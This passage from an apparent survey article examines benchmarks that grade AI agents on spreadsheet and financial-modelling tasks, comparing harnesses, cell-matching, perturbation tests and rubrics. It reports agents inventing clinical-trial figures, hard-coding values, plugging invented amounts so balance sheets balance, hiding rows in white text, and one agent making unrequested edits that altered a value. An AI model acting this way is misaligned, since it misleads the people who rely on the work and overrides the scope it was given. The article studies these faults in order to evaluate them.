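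The companies and their data are real, and the data includes late reports and inconsistent accounting terms. The environment lacks confidential deal information and colleagues whom a junior banker could ask. It is also closed, so the agent can face problems that a banker could resolve with a web search. One task required a table of competing drugs, including one from ASLAN Pharmaceuticals. The filings tool returned nothing for that company, and the agent invented clinical trial results when it should have marked the data as unavailable. An agent that makes up figures under these conditions might well do so in a bank too.

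Much of the work in this environment is programming. Terminal commands, often used to run Python scripts, made up 44% of the agents' tool calls and failed 11% of the time, compared with 1.6% for market data requests. Lau and colleagues found that faulty code or formulas were the first thing to go wrong in 41% of GPT-5.4's failures. So a low score can come partly from weak programming, even when the agent understands the finance.

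### Three comparisons of harnesses

On SWE-bench tasks, a better harness once raised GPT-4's score about tenfold. Three spreadsheet benchmarks have since tested the same model in several harnesses, and their results seem to conflict on how much the harness matters.

Lau and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three open-source harnesses, OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose. Each harness kept its own tools and built-in instructions, while the tasks and the environment stayed the same. The score, which is the weighted share of rubric criteria that the files meet, hardly changed between harnesses, but cost and speed varied. With GPT-5.2, OpenHands took about 30 minutes and cost $2.32 per task, while OpenCode took 16 minutes and cost $1.10. In one run, an agent in Goose made more than 130 tool calls over 50 minutes, many of them repeated searches for shares that had stopped trading.

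Poeltl and colleagues compared a wider range of products:

- web products such as ChatGPT and Claude Cowork, which a script operated through a browser
- the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, in a container with LibreOffice
- Anthropic's and OpenAI's add-ins, which edit the workbook directly in the online version of Excel
- the researchers' own harness, which recalculates the workbook in LibreOffice after every formula edit and stops after 40 calls to the model

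A workbook passes only if all its final answers are correct and it fails no more than a few of the quality criteria. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. The pass rate changed sharply when the same model ran in a different product, such as GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT instead of Codex, but the share of workbooks with correct answers varied little across the commercial products.

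*SpreadsheetBench 2* tested the model GLM-5 on 50 tasks in four harnesses. One was the benchmark's own, based on a harness for software repairs, and the others were the coding agents Claude Code, Cline and Kilo Code. The agents got similar shares of the target cells right, but the best harness produced a completely correct workbook on almost twice as many tasks as either of the worst two.

| Comparison | Average of partial credit | All-or-nothing results |
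|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, three harnesses | 52.9 to 53.2 with Claude Opus 4.6; 54.5 to 56.7 with GPT-5.2 | No figures by harness |
| Poeltl and colleagues, commercial products | Similar for leading models in web and coding products | Correct answers: similar. Pass rate: very different |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2*, four harnesses | Target cells: within about 4 points, best 46.3% | Whole workbook: 15.5%, 14.2%, 8.7% and 8.7% |

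### Why the comparisons disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics. Averaging partial credit can hide a difference that is visible when every cell must be correct. Suppose a workbook has 100 cells to fill and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently. The whole workbook will be correct about 37% of the time. If accuracy per cell falls to 98%, this drops to 13%. Real errors tend to cluster, because one wrong input spoils many cells, so the true effect is less extreme.

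Poeltl and colleagues' results support this explanation. The leading models got similar average scores in the coding agents and the web products, but not always similar pass rates. If the researchers had reported only the average, they might have concluded, like Lau and colleagues, that the harness has little effect on quality. Lau and colleagues might have found larger differences if they had compared pass rates.

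Strictness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Poeltl and colleagues' accuracy measure was stable even though one wrong answer is enough to fail. The difference is probably due to what each metric covers. Poeltl and colleagues attribute 72% of the wrong final answers to misread instructions or a lack of professional judgement, and a different set of tools won't easily fix either. The pass rate also depends on how the workbook is laid out and documented, which a product's built-in instructions and tools can affect much more.

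The product a model runs in can change a workbook in ways that don't affect the answers but can determine whether it passes. Claude models in Anthropic's Excel add-in answered about as accurately as in Claude Cowork, often with more compact calculations, but they explained fewer formulas and were less likely to name the key inputs. When run in Codex, GPT-6 Astra set up input cells to reject invalid entries, but in ChatGPT it added the same rules with the warnings switched off.

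The cell score in *SpreadsheetBench 2* covers only the target cells, but a workbook counts as completely correct only if every other cell also has the right value. A harness whose agent accidentally changes other cells could therefore have a normal cell score but few completely correct workbooks. *SpreadsheetBench 2* suggests that general coding harnesses produce plausible edits but struggle to get the whole task right.

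That result may also be due to chance. The best and worst harnesses differ by the equivalent of about three of the 50 tasks, and the creators report no error bars. Sigurðarson ran one unchanged agent five times on 100 SpreadsheetBench tasks, and 12 of them switched between pass and fail, even with settings meant to make the model's choices as predictable as possible. Poeltl and colleagues also tried each task only once, though they used twice as many tasks.

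The harnesses also probably varied less in Lau and colleagues' study than in Poeltl and colleagues'. Lau and colleagues compared three general-purpose agents that all wrote Python scripts in the same container and received the same detailed advice about recalculation and formatting. Poeltl and colleagues compared complete commercial products, some of which use different spreadsheet programs.

A weak harness probably leaves more room for improvement. Campos reports that Witan Labs raised its agent's score on a private benchmark from about 50% to 74% by replacing about 15 separate tools with one programming environment that remembers earlier results. Better search, formula tracing and bug fixes then helped raise the score to 92%. But the company sells this kind of tool, and four or five new models came out during the work, so the changes to the harness may not explain the whole gain.

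Poeltl and colleagues' comparison is the most relevant of the three for anyone choosing a product, because it tests what a customer would use. It can't isolate which part of a product causes a difference in results. The companies can also change their web products and add-ins without notice, and these don't show a version number, so Poeltl and colleagues recorded the date of every attempt.

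## Comparing cells with a reference workbook

Once a grader has an up-to-date workbook from the agent, it can compare each cell with the same cell in the reference workbook, which is the expert's finished version. This is the closest spreadsheet equivalent to hidden tests, because every cell has an expected value and nobody has to judge the result by eye.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* applies the method to business workbooks that average almost 12 sheets. It has 321 tasks. In 100 financial modelling tasks, the agent fills gaps in a model of about 15 sheets. In 97 template tasks, it completes a simpler workbook, usually with a single sheet. In 100 debugging tasks, it must find and repair errors that experts planted. In the last 24, it creates charts, which an AI judge marks against a checklist.

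### How two files produce a test

The benchmark identifies target cells by comparing the workbook the agent receives with the reference, so nobody needs to write tests by hand. A target cell is any cell whose value or formula has to change, and every other cell should stay as it is.

Many target cells are not mentioned in the instruction. In one published example, a company forecast for 2026 to 2030, the agent has to calculate tax, transport costs, vehicle depreciation and other items on three sheets, which don't include the cash flow statement. But the cash flow statement starts from a 2026 profit of $28.1 million in the unfinished workbook and $18.4 million in the reference, because the reference deducts the missing costs. The agent doesn't have to edit that cell, but its value must change, so it is a target cell too.

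The average financial modelling task has about 1,165 target cells, many of which probably update automatically once the agent has filled in the right rows.

The benchmark reports two figures:

- The cell score is the share of a task's target cells whose computed values match the reference, averaged over all the tasks.
- Task accuracy is the share of tasks in which every cell of the workbook matches, including the cells that should not change.

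Task accuracy therefore includes a regression check, like the pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench. An agent that accidentally changes even one cell elsewhere fails the task, even if every target cell is right.

Something similar, though less clear-cut, happened with a valuation model of the software company Atlassian. The workbook uses green text for links to other sheets, blue for typed inputs and black for calculations, and the task was to correct cells with the wrong text colour. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the convention correctly but began auditing the workbook more generally. It made 13 fixes, mostly to formulas nobody had asked it to change, and skipped the cells that needed recolouring. In one cell that only needed blue text, it changed the value from −0.3 to 0.3. A reviewer who checked only the colours could easily have missed that change.

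The regression check is more thorough for spreadsheets than for software, because it compares the whole workbook, while SWE-bench can detect damage only in features that have tests. It is also stricter. If the rule is read literally, an agent fails for writing a helpful note in a blank cell or correcting a real mistake outside the task. The benchmark's instructions do include a warning not to alter filled cells unless the task requires it.

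### Scores from March 2026

The best of the eight models tested was Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the cell score first and task accuracy second.

| Category | Target cells per task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 66 | 92.0% / 52.6% | 83.8% / 35.1% | 86.1% / 28.9% |
| Financial modelling | 1,165 | 89.7% / 34% | 87.1% / 33% | 85.3% / 31% |
| Debugging | 657 | 50.4% / 12% | 39.1% / 8% | 41.9% / 7% |

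Claude Opus 4.6 completed 97 of these 297 tasks, or 33%. Its official overall score of 34.89% also includes the charts. All eight scores on the leaderboard that Ma and colleagues run with their partners date from 26 March 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since then, so the scores describe agents from early 2026.

With 100 tasks, a score of 34% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the small differences between the models' three financial modelling scores could be due to chance. The gap between the cell score and task accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

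Products made for spreadsheets did no better. The creators had people run four of them by hand on 30 difficult tasks, and the best, Claude for Excel, reached 15.4% accuracy.

### Why most cells can be right and most workbooks wrong

A small error rate per cell is enough to spoil most 100-cell workbooks, and the average modelling task has more than ten times as many target cells. The surprising thing is therefore that an agent with 89.69% of the cells right completes any of these tasks. If each cell were right with a probability of 0.8969, independently of the others, the chance of completing an average modelling task would be

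0.8969^1165 ≈ 10^−55

An agent like that would never complete a task of this size. If its errors were independent, it would need to get about 99.9% of the cells right to complete 34% of such tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 34% with far lower accuracy per cell, so its errors must be concentrated in some workbooks, with none in others.

The 34 completed workbooks have a cell score of 100%, so the other 66 must average (89.69 − 34) / 0.66, or about 84%. In a workbook of average size, that is a cluster of roughly 180 wrong cells.

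Because formulas link cells, one entry can determine whether hundreds of others are correct. If the growth rate for 2026 is wrong, for example, revenue is wrong in that year and every later one, and so are the profit, tax and cash figures that depend on it.

In a model of the car-repair chain Monro, the agent had to find values that the workbook counted twice. It found all three cases but fixed only two. In the third, the lines for short-term and long-term lease debts took their figures from the same cells. The agent grouped this case with some patterns that really were ambiguous and left it alone. That decision made about 10% of the target cells wrong, including one that showed 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14.

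If errors were independent between decisions instead of between cells, about ten decisions per workbook would produce the observed result, since 0.8969^10 is about 34%. This estimate is rough because the tasks also differ in difficulty, and a mix of easy and very hard workbooks would produce some clustering of errors even if no cell depended on another.

Because errors cluster, the cell score weights each mistake by the number of cells that depend on it, which makes the score hard to interpret. A wrong growth rate can make hundreds of cells wrong, while a wrong formula for the final share price may affect only one, even if that price is the only number the client reads. Task accuracy avoids this problem by failing a workbook for any mistake, but then a workbook with one wrong cell scores the same as an empty one. The two scores are more useful together than either is alone.

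### Ten kinds of planted error

Debugging was the hardest category by a wide margin. In a published example, the agent has to audit the file thoroughly. It gets a list of the kinds of problem it might find, but not their locations. There are ten types of planted error. The scores below are the percentage of target cells that each model got right.

| Planted error | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
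| Wrong plus or minus sign | 86.6 | 20.3 |
| Lookup set up incorrectly | 57.6 | 48.3 |
| Reference that goes wrong when someone copies the formula | 56.5 | 32.4 |
| Inconsistent colours | 48.5 | 61.9 |
| Mixed units, such as thousands and millions | 45.0 | 31.9 |
| Broken or missing link between sheets | 43.7 | 44.1 |
| Value counted twice | 40.3 | 56.6 |
| Number typed into a formula | 39.5 | 31.3 |
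| Average over the wrong range | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| Formula that shows an error message | 18.4 | 22.3 |

If the tasks are spread evenly, each type has only about ten, so a gap between two models on one row could come from a few workbooks. However, all eight models score 23% or lower on the last row.

Errors with a visible message are the hardest to repair. Excel shows `#REF!` when a formula refers to a cell that no longer exists, and every formula that depends on the broken one shows the same message. In a model of a buyout of the software company Amdocs, `#REF!` fills nearly the whole forecast of the investors' returns. The agent has to trace the formulas back through other sheets to find the source of the error.

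Two of the ten types don't fit a simple comparison of values. Recolouring a cell doesn't change its value, and replacing a typed number with a link to the same number may not change it either. In the Atlassian case, the agent got no credit for the cells it left in the wrong colour, so the grader must check more than the values for those tasks.

### Why the agents failed

The creators read a sample of Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts, defined six kinds of failure, and had Claude Code sort the attempts into them. The two most common were not inspecting the workbook enough and changing the wrong cells. Misunderstanding the task, formatting the output badly and running out of turns were less common.

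Lack of effort doesn't fully explain the first of these, since Claude Opus 4.6 spent more than 60% of its debugging steps on inspection. Some of the labels are questionable. The Monro failure is labeled as insufficient inspection, although the agent had found the error and decided not to fix it. Another case has two labels, even though each attempt is supposed to have one main cause. The general finding that agents struggle to work out how a large workbook fits together seems sound, but the exact proportions are less reliable.

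### Where the comparison breaks down

Comparing cells with a reference workbook works only if the location of each answer is known in advance. *SpreadsheetBench 2* ensures this by giving the agent an existing workbook with instructions to preserve the layout, so even its financial modelling tasks involve completing a model someone else designed. If the agent built the workbook from scratch, comparing cells by position would reject a correct share price on an unexpected sheet, and one extra row near the top would make everything below it count as wrong.

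The cell score also compares only computed values, so hard-coded values can pass in place of formulas. Customer-service benchmarks that compare only the final state of a database have a similar weakness. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study of simulated airline bookings by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8–17% of the changes agents made to the database broke the airline's policy even though the final records matched the reference.

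The reference may also be wrong or debatable. For *NumTrace* (2026), a benchmark about tracing figures back to company filings, a financial analyst checked an early version of the reference answers and found 820 of 853 separate items (96.1%) correct. Even a few errors matter under an all-or-nothing rule, because an agent can pass a task with a wrong reference cell only by repeating the mistake.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* tried to prevent this by having two finance professionals solve each task without seeing the reference. It dropped about 80 of roughly 400 candidate tasks and repaired 96 of the 321 it kept. Some doubtful answers seem to have survived. One task is to calculate the ratio of debt to equity in a model of Procter & Gamble, and the reference counts only long-term borrowing as debt. Claude Opus 4.6 also included short-term borrowing, as the neighbouring ratio does, and its results were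 about twice as high as the reference's. The paper calls the long-term definition conventional, but many analysts use total debt. The agent deserves some criticism for copying the neighbouring formula without considering which definition applied, but a reviewer could reasonably have accepted the result with a note explaining the choice.

### Three cells out of 73

The lowest cell score among the published modelling cases is 4.1%, with only three of the 73 target cells matching the reference. The case is a bank's financial model with six groups of empty cells, including book value per share, growth in total funding and a row that checks whether the balance sheet balances. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its formulas from general financial knowledge. For instance, it used the textbook definition of book value per share, which is total equity divided by the number of shares.

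There is a good case for this verdict. The agent's formulas used reasonable definitions but referred to the wrong rows and columns, so the numbers were wrong under any definition. The agent also filled in cells that other formulas needed to be empty, and one existing formula returned `#VALUE!` instead of 0.0236. A bank could not have used the file, and a manager would expect a new analyst to check how similar rows work before adding to them.

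It was fair to fail the agent, but its 4.1% score understates how much finance it knew and overstates how much work remained. If a formula points to the wrong row, a reviewer who spots the problem can fix it once and copy the correction across all the years. The agent gets no credit for choosing the right calculation, and an agent that filled the cells with random numbers would score almost the same. Some of the mismatches may also reflect conventions specific to this workbook, which the agent had to infer from other rows.

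### Asking for an answer instead of a file

Grading one short answer instead of a file avoids the problems with layout. The agent does a piece of office research, and a program compares its answer with the correct one. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Databricks, has 133 questions of this kind. The answers are in 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins going back to 1939, many scanned from paper.

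For one question, the agent must collect the annual interest on the federal debt for 1961 to 1967, fit a straight line to it, and calculate how far the actual figure for 1968 was from the line, in billions of dollars to six decimal places. The agent can use any tools and arrange its calculations however it likes. In the main results, the answer must match the reference exactly. VentureBeat compared the approach with coding benchmarks, because marking an answer requires no human judgement.

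In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly from the original PDFs, compared with 36.1% for GPT-5.4 and 18.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three scored below 5% without documents or web access, so they could not have relied on memorized answers. In May, OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reported 50% for GPT-5.5 and called it a new record.

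Much of the difficulty is in reading the pages. When Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave the agents text that Databricks' own software had extracted from the PDFs, the best score rose to 56.4%. Given only the relevant pages in that format, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.9%. Many of the remaining errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong statistical formula. The Treasury also revises its figures in later bulletins, and agents often stopped at the first plausible number even when told to use the latest one.

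The questions are hard for people too. On a sample of 30 from a larger set that includes easier questions, annotators who had helped write the benchmark got 34.6% right, compared with 50% for agents. People did better than agents on *AGORA* (2026), a similar benchmark based on collections of workplace documents. On 40 of its questions, graduate researchers scored 82.5% and the strongest model scored 60%. The researchers could search the documents as text, which may explain part of the difference. Whether agents beat people at this kind of research seems to depend a lot on the state of the documents and how strictly the grader treats small mistakes.

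The format is still hard for newer models. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, published in mid-2026, has 90 new questions about federal accounts from 1793 onwards. One is how much John Jay earned as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793. To answer it, the agent must know that "do." in an old ledger means "ditto", and must count only the payments from July and November. Four leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 37.5% in their makers' own coding agents. The same models averaged 52.8% in Genie, an agent Databricks sells. The winning team in a competition between universities reached 63.3%.

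Grading only an exact answer avoids disputes about layout, but it also means the agent doesn't have to produce a workbook. An agent can get full marks with a Python script that nobody sees, while an analyst who did the same research would usually have to hand over a file that a colleague could check and update the following year.

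## Changing the inputs to test the formulas

Managers try their own assumptions in a financial model, so a workbook that is correct when the agent delivers it can become useless as soon as someone changes an input.

Take one cell from a discounted cash flow valuation. If cash flows grow at a constant rate for ever, the terminal value is

terminal value = cash flow × (1 + growth) / (discount rate − growth)

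With a cash flow of $100 million, growth of 2% and a discount rate of 8.5%, the result is 102 / 0.065, or about $1,569 million. If the discount rate rises to 10%, the result falls to 102 / 0.08, or $1,275 million. A cell where someone typed 1,569 stays at 1,569, which is 23% too high.

A perturbation test exposes such a cell. It changes an input, recalculates the workbook and checks whether the outputs move to the expected values.

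Agents often fail this test. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, both agents tested often replaced formulas with fixed values, so their models looked complete but nobody could update them. One agent built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a table that a single built-in Excel feature can produce. Some balance sheets balanced only because an agent inserted invented amounts, and they would probably stop balancing as soon as an input changed.

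Some numbers in a model have to be typed in because they are its assumptions. Poeltl and colleagues' *MBABench-2.0* allows typed numbers that the agent marks as inputs, and treats only those typed into calculations as errors. Yen and colleagues give the example of a 2% rate typed into several formulas. To change it to 3%, the user has to edit every formula, and missing one leaves the model using both rates.

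### Errors with no effect yet

People's spreadsheets contain similar hidden faults. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) audited 25 spreadsheets in use at five organisations. Two researchers examined each file independently, then discussed every suspicious cell with the person who had built it. They confirmed 117 errors in 16 spreadsheets and none in the other nine. Kundurthy and colleagues cite these errors, but the audit of 50 spreadsheets was an earlier study by Powell's team, which found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells.

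Fixing 47 of the 117 errors changed nothing. Often a formula referred to the wrong cell, but the right cell happened to contain the same value. Some developers knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and had kept it because the answer was correct. But one correction changed a result by more than $100 million.

Powell and colleagues call many of the errors benign, which is reasonable for a spreadsheet that nobody will use again. But in a model that people keep changing, two cells that both contain 5% today may contain 4% and 6% next quarter, and a formula that refers to the wrong one will then use the wrong rate.

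The audits probably missed some faults. Powell and colleagues mostly ignored hard-coded numbers, the most common bad practice in their earlier study, because these were unlikely to be outright errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that the inspectors in the 50-spreadsheet audit spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each file.

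### Testing spreadsheets as programs

Programmers look for such faults by writing tests, but *Mutation Operators for Spreadsheets* (Abraham and Erwig, 2009) pointed out that Excel had no built-in way to create and run them. *What you see is what you test* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 1998) had already proposed a method for people who aren't programmers. The user enters some inputs, then ticks the outputs that are right and crosses the ones that are wrong. The software stores each judgement as a test and shades the cells most likely to contain a fault. It also turns a cell's border from red to blue as the user tests more of the connections between its formula and other cells. *Testing Homogeneous Spreadsheet Grids* (Burnett, Sheretov and colleagues) later adapted the method to large blocks of similar formulas, where testing each cell separately takes too long.

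A set of tests can itself be weak. To measure this, Abraham and Erwig adapted mutation testing from software. A program makes many copies of a spreadsheet and plants one small fault in each, based on the mistakes people make. Each faulty copy is called a mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. Some mutants give the same output as the original for every possible input, so no test can kill them, and the score leaves them out:

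mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that a test could kill × 100%

Suppose a workbook's discount rate and borrowing rate are both 8.5%, and a mutant of the terminal value formula uses the borrowing rate instead of the discount rate. With the original inputs, both versions give 1,569 and the mutant survives. If the test raises only the discount rate to 10%, the original formula gives 1,275 and the mutant still gives 1,569, so the test kills it. Errors of this kind had no effect in many of the audited spreadsheets.

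Benchmark builders could use the same technique to check their own tests, by planting faults in the reference workbook and counting how many the tests catch. *SpreadsheetBench 2* already plants faults for its debugging tasks.

### One solution, three files

Programming contests run each entry on several sets of data, because a program can give the right answer for one example and fail on another. Ma and colleagues used the same method in the original SpreadsheetBench in 2024, after noticing that some solutions on Excel forums worked only for the file attached to the question. The benchmark has 912 instructions and 2,729 test files, including altered versions of the spreadsheets. In the standard setup, the model writes its solution once, as code, and the grading software runs that code on each version of the file.

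The benchmark reports two scores, each modelled on a programming contest. The soft score is the share of a task's files that the solution gets right, averaged over all tasks. The hard score is the share of tasks in which the solution gets every file right. A solution that works on two of a task's three files gets 0.67 on the soft score and 0 on the hard score for that task.

GPT-4o's best soft score was 18.35%, and its hard score was 15.02%. The four Excel experts had a soft score of 71.33% and a hard score of 62%. Even experts quite often write solutions that fail when the data changes. Each of their 50 tasks had three files, and the scores imply that in 7 to 14 tasks their solution worked on one or two of the files but not all three.

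However, this method changes the data before the solution runs. A Python script can read each new file, calculate the right answer and write it into the workbook as a fixed number. The script passes on all three files, even though the user gets a workbook that won't update. To test the workbook itself, the grader has to change an input after the agent has finished.

### BlueFin's tasks and criteria

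BlueFin, the benchmark by Kundurthy and colleagues, includes tests of this kind. It has 131 tasks of three types:

- In 82 manipulation tasks, the agent changes an existing workbook, for example by adding a debt schedule.
- In 39 interrogation tasks, it answers a question about a workbook.
- In 10 synthesis tasks, it builds a workbook from a written request, such as the Take-Two valuation.

In many interrogation tasks, the agent has to change the inputs itself. In one, about a loan secured on oil stocks, the agent must find the maximum advance in week 20 if the stock's price rises by 10%, the share of its value that the lender will advance falls from 85% to 75%, and the grace and payout periods both halve. The first two changes alone would give about $121 million. The correct answer is $113 million, presumably because the shorter periods reduce the advance further.

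Each interrogation task has one correct answer. The other 92 tasks are graded on 3,225 criteria, about 35 per task. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the criteria, and finance experts checked and revised them.

| Group | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula correctness | 1,082 | Is the loan's rate its spread plus the market rate or the floor, whichever is higher? |
| Output validation | 765 | Is revenue in 2031 within 2% of $10,342 million? |
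| Perturbation | 468 | After a switch from the base case to the bull case, is the share price within 2% of $255.11? |
| Model integration | 383 | Does the valuation sheet take the discount rate from the sheet that calculates it? |
| Presentation | 334 | Are typed assumptions in blue? |
| Pitfalls | 193 | Does any cell show an error message? (If so, the workbook loses points.) |

In the Take-Two task, for example, switching to the more optimistic "bull" case should raise the constant-growth share price from $218.75 to about $255.

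An AI judge marks the workbooks, because a fixed script wouldn't know where the agent had put the share price. The judge is GPT-5.4, whose verdicts were close to those of human experts in a separate check. For each perturbation criterion, its instructions are to:

1. read the current output
2. change the input
3. recalculate the workbook
4. read the output again and compare it with the expected value
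5. restore the original input and recalculate

If the output doesn't move, the workbook fails the criterion. The tolerance is usually 2%, though some criteria allow more.

The same instructions also describe a quicker check of whether the output's formula refers to the input, directly or through other cells. A judge that did only this check would pass a formula that uses the discount rate incorrectly, so the results depend on the judge carrying out all five steps.

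### Results for five models

Kundurthy and colleagues tested five leading models from the first half of 2026 on their 120 private tasks. None reached 50% overall, with GPT-5.5 scoring 49.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 49.2%. All five did better at building a workbook than at changing one, probably because new formulas in an existing workbook have to fit someone else's layout. But only nine of the private tasks were synthesis tasks.

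The next table covers the 75 private manipulation tasks. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of criteria passed, and the last shows how often the model recalculated the workbook while working.

| Model | Formula correctness | Output validation | Perturbation | Tasks with recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2 | 42.9 | 33.5 | Not given |
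| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5 | 48.1 | 32.9 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8 | 43.2 | 24.4 | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 48.6 | 20.3 | 14.8 | Under 50% |

Every model's pass rate was about 30 points lower on perturbation criteria than on formula criteria. Kundurthy and colleagues list several faults that can make a workbook fail when its inputs change, including hard-coded intermediate values, formulas replaced with constants, and circular calculations that never settle.

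The gap overstates how many workbooks fail to update, though. An output passes only if it reaches the right new value, so a workbook that was wrong before the change will usually still be wrong after it, even if all its formulas update. Common mistakes included adding a cost instead of subtracting it and entering 5% as 5. GPT-5.5 passed 43.3% of the checks on values at the original inputs, so only 6 points of its 25-point drop appear after the inputs change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about half of the drop appears then. This comparison is rough because the groups of checks cover different cells. A cleaner measure would count only the outputs that were correct before the change.

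The ranking of models on formula correctness is also uncertain. Gemini leads GPT-5.5 by 5.5 points in the paper's chart, but GPT-5.5 leads by 9.9 points in the text, perhaps because the chart and text cover different sets of tasks.

A live formula can still fail when an input changes. In a model of a merger between the gas producers EQT and Chesapeake, Gemini linked EQT's earnings to a cell that was right only while the current acquirer was selected. If the user chose the other company, someone would have to rewrite the formula. Gemini should have linked the earnings to two nearby columns that update with the selection.

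The other task was to spread yearly operating expenses across the months of a five-year period. Gemini linked the office rent to a blank cell, so changing the rent had no effect on the income statement. It also linked every later expense to a row one away from the correct one. Claude Opus 4.7 used the wrong rows too. GPT-5.5 used the right ones and scored 88%, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32% for Gemini.

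Newer AI models show a similar gap between formulas and numbers. In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), agents build complete Excel models from source files. In October 2026 the leading AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the numerical ones when building from scratch. Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if one of them contains a wrong number. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 86% and 60% on the same benchmark, so newer AI models have improved only slightly on both measures.

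Some of Vals AI's tasks include a switch between base, bull and bear cases, and the grader recalculates the workbook in Excel and checks it in all three cases. The published scores don't show how many workbooks were right in one case and wrong in another.

### Whether agents test their own work

Kundurthy and colleagues link the low perturbation scores to agents not recalculating. GPT-5.5 recalculated on every task and had the best perturbation score, while the two models that recalculated on fewer than half of the tasks had the worst. This explanation is plausible because an agent that never recalculates can't see what its formulas produce.

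However, five models are too few to establish this, and the two weakest had other problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the workbook unchanged on about 8% of the manipulation tasks, and Grok often left its work unfinished.

Recalculation alone also isn't enough to find a hard-coded value. An agent that recalculates at a discount rate of 8.5% gets 1,569 in the terminal value cell and sees no sign of a problem. To catch the error, it has to change the rate, as the grader does. An agent can run a few of these perturbation tests before it hands over the file, just as a coding agent can run a project's tests before submitting a fix.

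### Choosing inputs and expected outputs

Someone has to decide which inputs to change. BlueFin has about five perturbation criteria per task, which can't cover much of a large workbook. Powell and colleagues found that many spreadsheets calculated hundreds or thousands of results that no other cell used, though they had expected most to have a few key outputs.

The change also has to be large enough to put the old output outside the grader's tolerance. If the discount rate in the terminal value example rises only from 8.5% to 8.6%, the correct value falls to about 1,545. The old figure of 1,569 is still within 2% of that, so a hard-coded cell would pass a grader that checked only the tolerance. BlueFin's rule that the output must change catches the hard-coded cell, but not a live formula whose output changes by the wrong amount and stays within the tolerance.

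Knowing the right outputs is harder than changing the inputs. *Test-Driven Goal-Directed Debugging in Spreadsheets* (Abraham and Erwig, 2008) describes an Excel extension that generates the inputs automatically, but the user still has to judge whether the outputs are right. In BlueFin, the expected values presumably come from changing the same input in the expert's workbook. An agent can match them only if it uses the expert's assumptions and method, so the request has to specify both.

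Expected values can also be wrong. Kundurthy and colleagues illustrate a perturbation criterion with an example in which raising the discount rate from 8.5% to 10% is expected to increase a company's value from $3,820 million to about $4,205 million. In an ordinary valuation, a higher discount rate lowers the value. The example may just be careless, but if it were used as a real criterion, it would fail every correct workbook.

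A grader could change the inputs and run hundreds of tests that don't need an expert's answer. For example, the balance sheet should balance whatever growth rate the user enters, and a company's value should fall when the discount rate rises. These tests are weaker than checking against an expert's answer, because a model can pass both and still give the wrong share price, but they would expose a balance sheet that balances only because of an invented amount.

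### Models that go in circles

Many financial models contain a deliberate loop. Suppose a company must borrow enough to cover $100 million of spending plus 10% interest on the loan itself. The loan and the interest depend on each other. A spreadsheet program can solve this by repeating the calculation, getting a loan of $100 million, then $110 million, then $111 million, and settling at about $111.1 million. BlueFin's recalculation tool has the option to repeat calculations switched on.

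A faulty loop of formulas may never settle on one value. In the merger task, Claude Opus 4.7 calculated new borrowing from the change in cash, which already included that borrowing. In a simplified version, a company is $50 million short, so the formula sets borrowing to $50 million. That removes the shortfall, so the next calculation sets borrowing to 0 and the shortfall returns. The cell alternates between the two values, and its final value depends on when the program stops recalculating.

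Loops can also interfere with later tests. If changing an input produces an error inside a loop, the error can persist after the judge restores the original input, because the cells in the loop keep passing it to one another. Starting each test with a fresh copy of the workbook avoids this problem.

### Sensible assumptions

A perturbation test can show that a model responds correctly to a discount rate of 10%, but not whether 10% is a sensible rate for the company. Among the analysts Lu and colleagues compared, discount rates for the same company differed by a median of 1.47 percentage points. That is almost as large as the change from 8.5% to 10% in the example above, which cut the terminal value by 19%.

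Agents seem to choose discount rates less carefully than analysts do. In 532 completed runs that reported a discount rate, 40% of the rates were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in 120 professional workbooks. An agent that picks a round 10% can pass every perturbation test if its formulas use the rate correctly.

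## Rubrics for quality beyond correct numbers

A workbook can contain the right number in every cell, respond correctly when its inputs change, and still be hard for anyone else to use, which can be expensive. Poeltl and colleagues cite a case from 2008, when an unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to take on 179 more assets than it intended when buying from the failed bank Lehman Brothers.

Comparing values can't detect this kind of fault, so benchmark builders use a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. Each criterion usually has a weight, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

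### What a correct workbook can lack

An analyst's workbook goes to a manager, then to more senior staff, and often to the client's analysts. All of them need to find the assumptions and follow the calculations. Someone may also want to reuse the model next year with new dates.

A financial model is easier to reuse if it has a "single date driver", one labelled cell from which every other date is calculated. If a planned takeover is delayed by three months, the analyst changes that cell and the rest of the timeline updates.

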